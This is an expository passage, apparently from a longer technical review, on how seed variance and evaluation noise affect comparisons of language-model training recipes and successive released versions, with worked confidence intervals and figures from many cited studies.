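Small models solve almost no math problems, so their scores on GSM8K and Minerva MATH can't distinguish good training data from bad. The probabilities the models assign to correct answers are much more informative. Switching from scores to these probabilities raised decision accuracy on 90% of the benchmarks, without any additional training.

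However, the gap between the best and worst model is a poor measure of the variance between recipes, because it depends on only two models and grows with the number of models tested. If 25 models were equally good and their scores differed only by random noise, the gap would still average 3.9 standard deviations, so a ratio of 1.2 or 1.9 is no evidence of any difference. Heineman and colleagues also use one final checkpoint per recipe, so the signal contains seed noise as well as real differences between recipes.

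They also averaged the scores of a model's last few checkpoints. For models with 60 million weights, this raised decision accuracy on the average of all 30 benchmarks from 68.9% to 71.3%. On most individual benchmarks, the change was under one percentage point.

### Pass marks, and differences with the wrong cause

Whether noise comes mainly from training or from testing can depend on how a researcher summarises the results. *Memory or a Clock?* reports 60 runs, using the same 30 seeds for an agent with memory and an agent without. On average, the agents with memory found the ball on 84.0% of the test maps, and those without memory found it on 58.9%. The author replayed every saved checkpoint three times to measure the noise from testing.

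| Measure | Share of the variation between runs due to evaluation noise |
|---|---|
| Final success rate, with memory | 16% |
| Final success rate, without memory | 37% |
| Average success during training, without memory | 75% |
| Whether the agent "acquired" the task, with memory | 76% |

An agent counted as having acquired the task if it reached a pass mark of at least 75% in two consecutive tests during training. Each test used only 32 maps, so an agent with a true success rate of 80% would have a standard error of up to 7 points and would often fall short by chance. When the author replayed the checkpoints, the verdict changed for 8 of the 30 agents with memory. The 76% is uncertain too, and the data are compatible with no real difference between seeds in this verdict.

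The third row has a different explanation. Agents without memory all learned at nearly the same rate, so evaluation noise made up most of the small variation between them. A high share of evaluation noise can mean that the test is poor or that the runs hardly differ.

The experiment also shows that a well-replicated difference between recipes can still mislead. Memory seemed to add 25 points, and the agent with memory did better on 29 of 30 seeds and tied on the other. But that agent was also almost four times larger, and it could use its memory to count steps. Counting helps because each episode ends after 32 steps and the reward shrinks with time.

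The author separated these effects using 20 new seeds and 64 new maps. The agent with memory succeeded 95.0% of the time. An agent of the same size without memory succeeded 65.1% of the time, or 91.7% when it was told the time step. Most of the apparent benefit of memory therefore came from knowing the time step. More seeds would have estimated the original 25-point difference more precisely but would not have revealed this, because every pair of agents differed in the same three ways.

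### Chosen recipes are not successive releases

DataDecide's recipes are easier to treat as a random sample than a developer's versions are, because they have no release order and no recipe builds on the results of an earlier one. But the recipes are still related, since ten of the 25 are versions or mixtures of a single dataset, DCLM, and six more are versions of another, Dolma. The 95% intervals assume that all 25 are independent draws from a wider population of recipes. Climate scientists sometimes make a similar assumption about models that share components.

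The recipes also differ only in their pretraining text. Developers who release a new version can change the model's size, architecture and post-training at the same time. Chang and colleagues varied size and post-training separately, and both had large effects. For their main recipe, the average non-refusal rate was 78% with 150 million weights, 70% with 300 million and 49% with 1 billion. Replacing the safety data with the same amount from other public sources lowered the rate for the largest size from 49% to 25%.

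A standard error of 3.4 for a single model is small compared with a change of more than 20 points. If the recipes had included these changes, the recipe would have accounted for far more than 51% of the variance. The designer of such an experiment largely determines that share by choosing how different the recipes are, as scenario designers do for climate projections.

Repeating every recipe multiplies the computation needed, so these experiments use small models. Chang and colleagues estimate that each of Madaan and colleagues' runs with 7 billion weights took about 15,000 processor-hours. This is lower than the estimate in the previous section but still 20 times as much as one of Chang and colleagues' own runs. A developer could use the variance between small runs as a rough guide to the random variation in a larger one, but the variance between 25 datasets gives no comparable guide to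 how much scores will change with the next release.

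## Evidence from successive released versions

When a developer releases a new version of a model, outsiders can give the old and new versions the same questions and see which answers changed. Studies that do this find that a small change in the total score is often the net result of much larger gains and losses on individual questions. But they compare only one checkpoint of each version, so some of these changes would also have appeared if the developer had retrained the old version with the same recipe.

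### Gains as the remainder of larger movements

MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test with about 12,000 questions in 14 subjects. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) gave 2,000 of the physics, law, psychology and economics questions to two pairs of small open models (Llama 3 and 3.1, and Qwen 2.5 and 3). Each model answered every question ten times. Cacioli counted a question as reliably changed if the share of correct answers differed between the two models in a pair by more than a threshold based on the typical answer noise, which in practice meant a difference of at least two answers in ten.

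| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in total score (points) | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Questions reliably better | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Questions reliably worse | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| No reliable change | 78.7% | 72.0% |

For Qwen, results improved on 306 questions and got worse on 254, so they changed on 28% of the test while the score rose 2.8 points. The Llama figures are less certain because the table's percentages add up to 21.3% changed, or 426 questions, but the counts elsewhere in the paper are 321 better and 270 worse, which would be 29.6%.

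The threshold is also too low for questions of medium difficulty. If both versions answer a question correctly half the time, chance alone will move the result by two or more answers in ten about 50% of the time. But most of the Qwen changes are far larger: the median shift among changed questions was nine answers in ten for Qwen and five in ten for Llama.

Cacioli also shuffled the version labels 1,000 times to see how many changes chance would produce. For Qwen, the cut-off was 299 questions in either direction, the same as if a coin toss had decided the direction of each of the 560 changes. The test therefore seems to check only whether improvements outnumber deteriorations. Qwen's 306 improvements narrowly exceeded the cut-off.

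Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and Qwen 3 got worse at law, while both improved in the other three subjects. Whether the result on a question changed in one family was only weakly correlated with whether it changed in the other (0.11). Someone who upgraded to Qwen 3 for legal questions because of its higher total score would have got a model that did worse on them.

### Vision, essay grading and relevance judging

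Commercial models show the same mixture of gains and losses. *GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognise something hidden in an image, such as an animal drawn in text symbols. Averaged over 12 kinds of task, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 2.9 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it gained 37 points on text with missing strokes and lost 33 on mirrored text. GPT-5.5 scored 6.7 points below GPT-5.1, and more than half of that drop came from the animals drawn in symbols, where the score fell from 44.6% to 0.9%. Evaluation noise can't explain a fall that large over 321 images, but a single change in how the model describes images might, because it gets credit only for naming the animal.

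A new version's answers can also all shift in the same direction. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade 977 Portuguese essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000, three times each.

| Update | Change in average grade |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

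All five shifts are larger than chance differences in grading would produce. If a school graded one class with Sonnet 4.5 and the next, equally good class with Sonnet 4.6, the second class would score 133 points lower. Sunkavalli suggests regrading a fixed set of essays after every update. Twenty essays would usually be enough to detect four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest shift would take about 100.

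Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, asked successive models to grade passages from 0 to 3 for relevance to a search query, and compared the grades with human ones. With a simple prompt, 2.3% of grades went from right to wrong between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, and 28.0% between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini.

The 28.0% must be a share of all grades, although the paper describes it as a share of the older model's correct grades. Exact agreement with the human grades fell from 55.8% to 35.6% on one set of queries and from 60.3% to 38.7% on another, and losing 28% of the correct grades would have lowered it by only about 16 points. GPT-5 Mini therefore misgraded about half of the items that GPT-4o Mini had graded correctly. With a more structured prompt, the same update raised agreement by 6 points on one set and 1 point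 on the other.

Yu and colleagues ran each Gemini model three times to rule out random variation in the answers as the cause of the differences between models. The agreement rate had a standard deviation below 0.1 points across runs, which shows that the released checkpoints grade differently. However, another training run of Gemini 3.8 Flash might also have graded differently from the one Google released.

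### The same-recipe control

Two models trained with the same recipe also answer many questions differently. Measuring changes in individual answers between versions therefore requires the same control that Kirouane and Petrocheilos used for total scores, which is to train the unchanged recipe again.

Let q be the probability that a run of the old recipe gets a particular question right, and r the same probability for the new recipe. Two runs of the old recipe disagree, one right and one wrong, with probability 2q(1 − q). For two runs of the new recipe the probability is 2r(1 − r), and for one run of each it is q(1 − r) + r(1 − q). Subtracting the average of the two same-recipe rates from the last one gives

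q(1 − r) + r(1 − q) − [q(1 − q) + r(1 − r)] = (q − r)²

Only this excess reflects a difference between the recipes. If q is 0.6 and r is 0.8, the two versions disagree on the question 44% of the time. Runs of the same recipe would disagree 40% of the time on average, so the excess is 4 percentage points, or (0.8 − 0.6)².

In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues at Amazon (2020) call an item a "negative flip" if the old model gets it right and the new model gets it wrong. They trained ResNet-18, a small image classifier, twice with the same recipe, and compared the negative flips between the two runs with those from an upgrade to the larger ResNet-50. In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) made the same comparison for the language model BERT on seven text classification tasks, fine-tuning the base model again with a new seed and separately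 replacing it with the larger version.

The table gives the percentage of test items whose results changed. The "wrong to right" figures follow from the published ones, because gains minus losses must equal the change in accuracy.

| Change of model | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, trained again | 6.44 | 6.39 | 12.83 |
| ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 | 4.89 | 9.28 | 14.17 |
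| BERT base, fine-tuned again | 4.31 | 3.78 | 8.09 |
| BERT base to BERT large | 4.57 | 6.02 | 10.59 |

Upgrading the image classifier caused fewer negative flips (answers that went from right to wrong) than retraining the old one, while upgrading BERT caused slightly more. In both cases, most of the total change would have happened without the upgrade, which mainly added items that went from wrong to right. Changing the model's design can do more damage. On a test of grammatical judgement, for example, moving from BERT to ALBERT caused negative flips in 10.7% of answers, compared with 3.4% for a new seed, and accuracy fell by 6.3 points.

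Yan and colleagues also replaced each model with an ensemble of 16 and averaged their outputs. Negative flips fell to 1.70% for retraining and 1.64% for the upgrade, while the total change was 3.5% for retraining and 7.2% for the upgrade. Averaging removed much of the run-to-run disagreement, which made the difference between the two designs clearer. Negative flips kept falling as the ensembles grew, even after accuracy stopped improving.

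*ELODI* (2022), a later paper on the same problem, reports that the flips ensembles prevent typically occur on images to which separately trained models give very different scores, rather than on borderline cases. The paper's method trains one model to imitate an ensemble, which keeps most of the benefit without the need to run many models.

Differences between two runs of the same recent language model recipe provide a rough control for comparing current model updates. *zip2zip++* (2026), which presents a way for models to process text in fewer tokens, reports two runs of its final recipe on GSM8K, a test of simple math word problems. The runs scored 67.8% and 66.0%, but their results differed on 240 of the 1,319 problems. The higher-scoring run alone solved 132 of these, and the other alone solved 108.

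*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) tested five updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families on the same benchmark. The models differ greatly in accuracy, so raw counts of flips are misleading. Yan and colleagues therefore divide the number of negative flips by the number expected if the two models' errors were unrelated. That ratio is about 40% for the two *zip2zip++* runs, and between about a third and a half for the five updates. On this evidence, a typical update loses about as many answers as retraining would. The comparison is only approximate, because the control comes from a different model.

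On MMLU-Pro, Sheng and Lu found that in each of the five updates, the new version got 25–29% of the old version's correct answers wrong, even though the change in accuracy ranged from −0.6 to +14.2 points. This pattern would appear if many answers flipped for reasons that have little to do with progress. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found that different models scoring above 60% on MMLU-Pro gave different answers to 16–38% of the questions, and concluded that this is not random noise. Without the disagreement rate between two runs of the same training recipe on the same questions, it is hard to tell how much of that disagreement reflects differences between recipes.

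The control should repeat the same stages of training as the update. Xie and colleagues' BERT runs all started from one pretrained model, so their control leaves out the randomness of pretraining, which had a large effect on individual answers in Chang and colleagues' experiment. *PolyPythias* (2025) compares individual answers across pretraining seeds, but its models have at most 410 million weights. If a developer instead makes a new version by training the old weights a little further, a control that starts from scratch will overstate the background variation. Such further training might be why so few grades changed between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash.

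### Predicting which answers will change

Sheng and Lu tested whether a user could tell in advance which correct answers an update would make wrong. They tried the new model's confidence and several measures of how far the update had shifted the model's probabilities or internal activity. On MMLU-Pro, low confidence predicted these errors well among questions that the old version had answered correctly, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.85. But users don't usually know which questions those are, and over all questions the AUC was only 0.59 to 0.63.

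On harder mathematics and on programming, comparing the two versions' probabilities often added useful information. No signal worked best for every task and update, and combining several rarely beat the best single one. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old version. Only one of the three trials they report brought a clear gain, 1.8 points on HumanEval, or three of its 164 problems.

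Flips may be hard to predict because many are accidents of a particular training run. Sheng and Lu have only one checkpoint of each version, so they can't test this explanation with their data.

### What developers publish

Developers' published scores seem to describe their released checkpoints fairly accurately. Epoch AI compared the scores reported for eight leading models from 2023 to 2025 with its own results on GPQA-Diamond, the 198-question science test. None of the eight differences was statistically significant. For example, OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch AI measured 84.5%, with a standard error of 2.2 points.

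With standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, the test could detect an exaggerated score only if the developer overstated it by at least 4 points. The standard errors are probably too wide for this comparison, because both sides presumably used the same questions and much of the question noise would cancel. None of the differences exceeds one standard error, which would happen only about 5% of the time if the standard errors were right. On average, the reported scores are 0.7 points higher than Epoch AI's.

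Epoch AI and the developer tested the same checkpoint of each model, so the agreement between their scores provides no information about seed variance. Epoch AI's table lists one reported score per model and doesn't include developer error bars or the number of training runs.

A survey of model cards by Choi and colleagues found that open models are rarely better in this respect, although the developers of Olmo 3 published scores for both midtraining runs of their larger model. Research papers have similar gaps. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) cites a review of 85 language-processing papers, more than half of which used seeds in risky ways and 24 of which relied on a single fixed seed.

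*Projected Distillation* (2026) clearly distinguishes error bars that come from testing one checkpoint repeatedly from those that come from three training runs. Repeated tests of one checkpoint typically give an error bar of about ±0.6 points on large benchmarks, while the three training runs scored 74.9, 31.1 and 68.8 on MATH-500. If the paper had reported only the best run with the narrow error bar, readers would not have known that the same recipe could produce a model that scores 31.

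Sometimes it is unclear which model was tested. Sunkavalli points out that hosted model names are often aliases, which a company can redirect to different weights. The company can also change the software that runs the model. Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable partway through that study, so nobody can repeat the comparison exactly.

The date a benchmark is run can also affect the score. The prompt format of the Llama models in *zip2zip++* includes the current date, and their GSM8K scores changed by 1.3 to 1.7 points when the test was repeated on a later day. Cacioli measured a gain of about the same size between Llama 3 and 3.1 on MMLU-Pro.

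### What an outsider can conclude

An outsider with one checkpoint per version can compare the checkpoints as precisely as the test allows, but has to assume a value for the seed variance to compare the training recipes.

*Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026) compares several training sets for a search model. The researchers considered three seeds too few to estimate the noise for each one, so they used the noise level from another recipe that they had trained with eight seeds. They state the assumption that all the recipes are equally noisy. Two of their six differences were too small to trust from one run, so they trained more runs. An outsider can borrow a noise level in the same way but usually can't do the extra training.

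Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5. Cacioli's figures imply that answer noise gives the difference between the two models a standard error of 5.5 points per question. Averaging over 2,000 questions reduces the standard error to 5.5/√2000, or 0.12 points. The Qwen 3 checkpoint is therefore better on these questions by 2.8 points, give or take 0.2.

A claim about how the checkpoints would compare on other, similar questions is less certain. Accuracy on the 560 changed questions moved by 0.77 on average, where 1 is the difference between never right and always right. No question can move by more than 1, so the average squared change on these questions is between 0.77² = 0.59 and 0.77. Averaging over all 2,000 questions gives a variance of 0.17 to 0.22, and dividing by 2,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 1 point. The 95% interval for the gap between the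 checkpoints is therefore 0.8 to 4.8 points in Qwen 3's favor.

For the recipes, each checkpoint also contributes its seed effect. If both recipes have a seed standard deviation of σ_s, the standard error of the gap is

√(1² + 2σ_s²)

No published repeat runs measure σ_s for these models on MMLU-Pro. The experiments described earlier suggest a plausible range, from 0.2 points on one benchmark in Madaan and colleagues' pretraining runs to 4.4 points in the Greek fine-tuning runs. The table covers most of this range.

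| Assumed seed standard deviation (points) | Standard error of the gap | 95% interval for the gap between recipes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.4 to 5.2 |
| 1 | 1.7 | −0.6 to 6.2 |
| 2 | 3.0 | −3.1 to 8.7 |
| 4 | 5.7 | −8.5 to 14.1 |

The interval excludes zero only if σ_s is below about 0.7 points, which is possible on a large test but is an assumption. A researcher who wants to credit the gain to Qwen 3's new training recipe needs this assumption, but a user choosing between the two released models doesn't.

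These intervals are also valid only if scores follow a bell curve and the developer didn't pick the best of several runs. Three runs like those in *Projected Distillation* would make even the last row too optimistic.

A large enough gap between versions remains significant under almost any reasonable assumption about seed variance. Sheng and Lu measured a gain of 14.2 points from Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 on 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions. Gemma 2 missed 217 questions that Gemma 1.1 had answered correctly and correctly answered about 643 that Gemma 1.1 had missed, which gives a standard error of 0.9 points for the difference between the two checkpoints. The difference between the training recipes is significant unless σ_s, the standard deviation across seeds, is above about 5 points.

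For smaller gaps, an outsider can reduce the effect of seeds somewhat by averaging over several benchmarks, because a run that is lucky on one is not always lucky on another. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the correlation between benchmarks was roughly 0.3. If that held for other models, averaging seven equally noisy benchmarks would cut the seed standard deviation by 37%, and adding more benchmarks could never cut it by more than 45%. Reducing it further would require a second training run, which usually only the developer can do.
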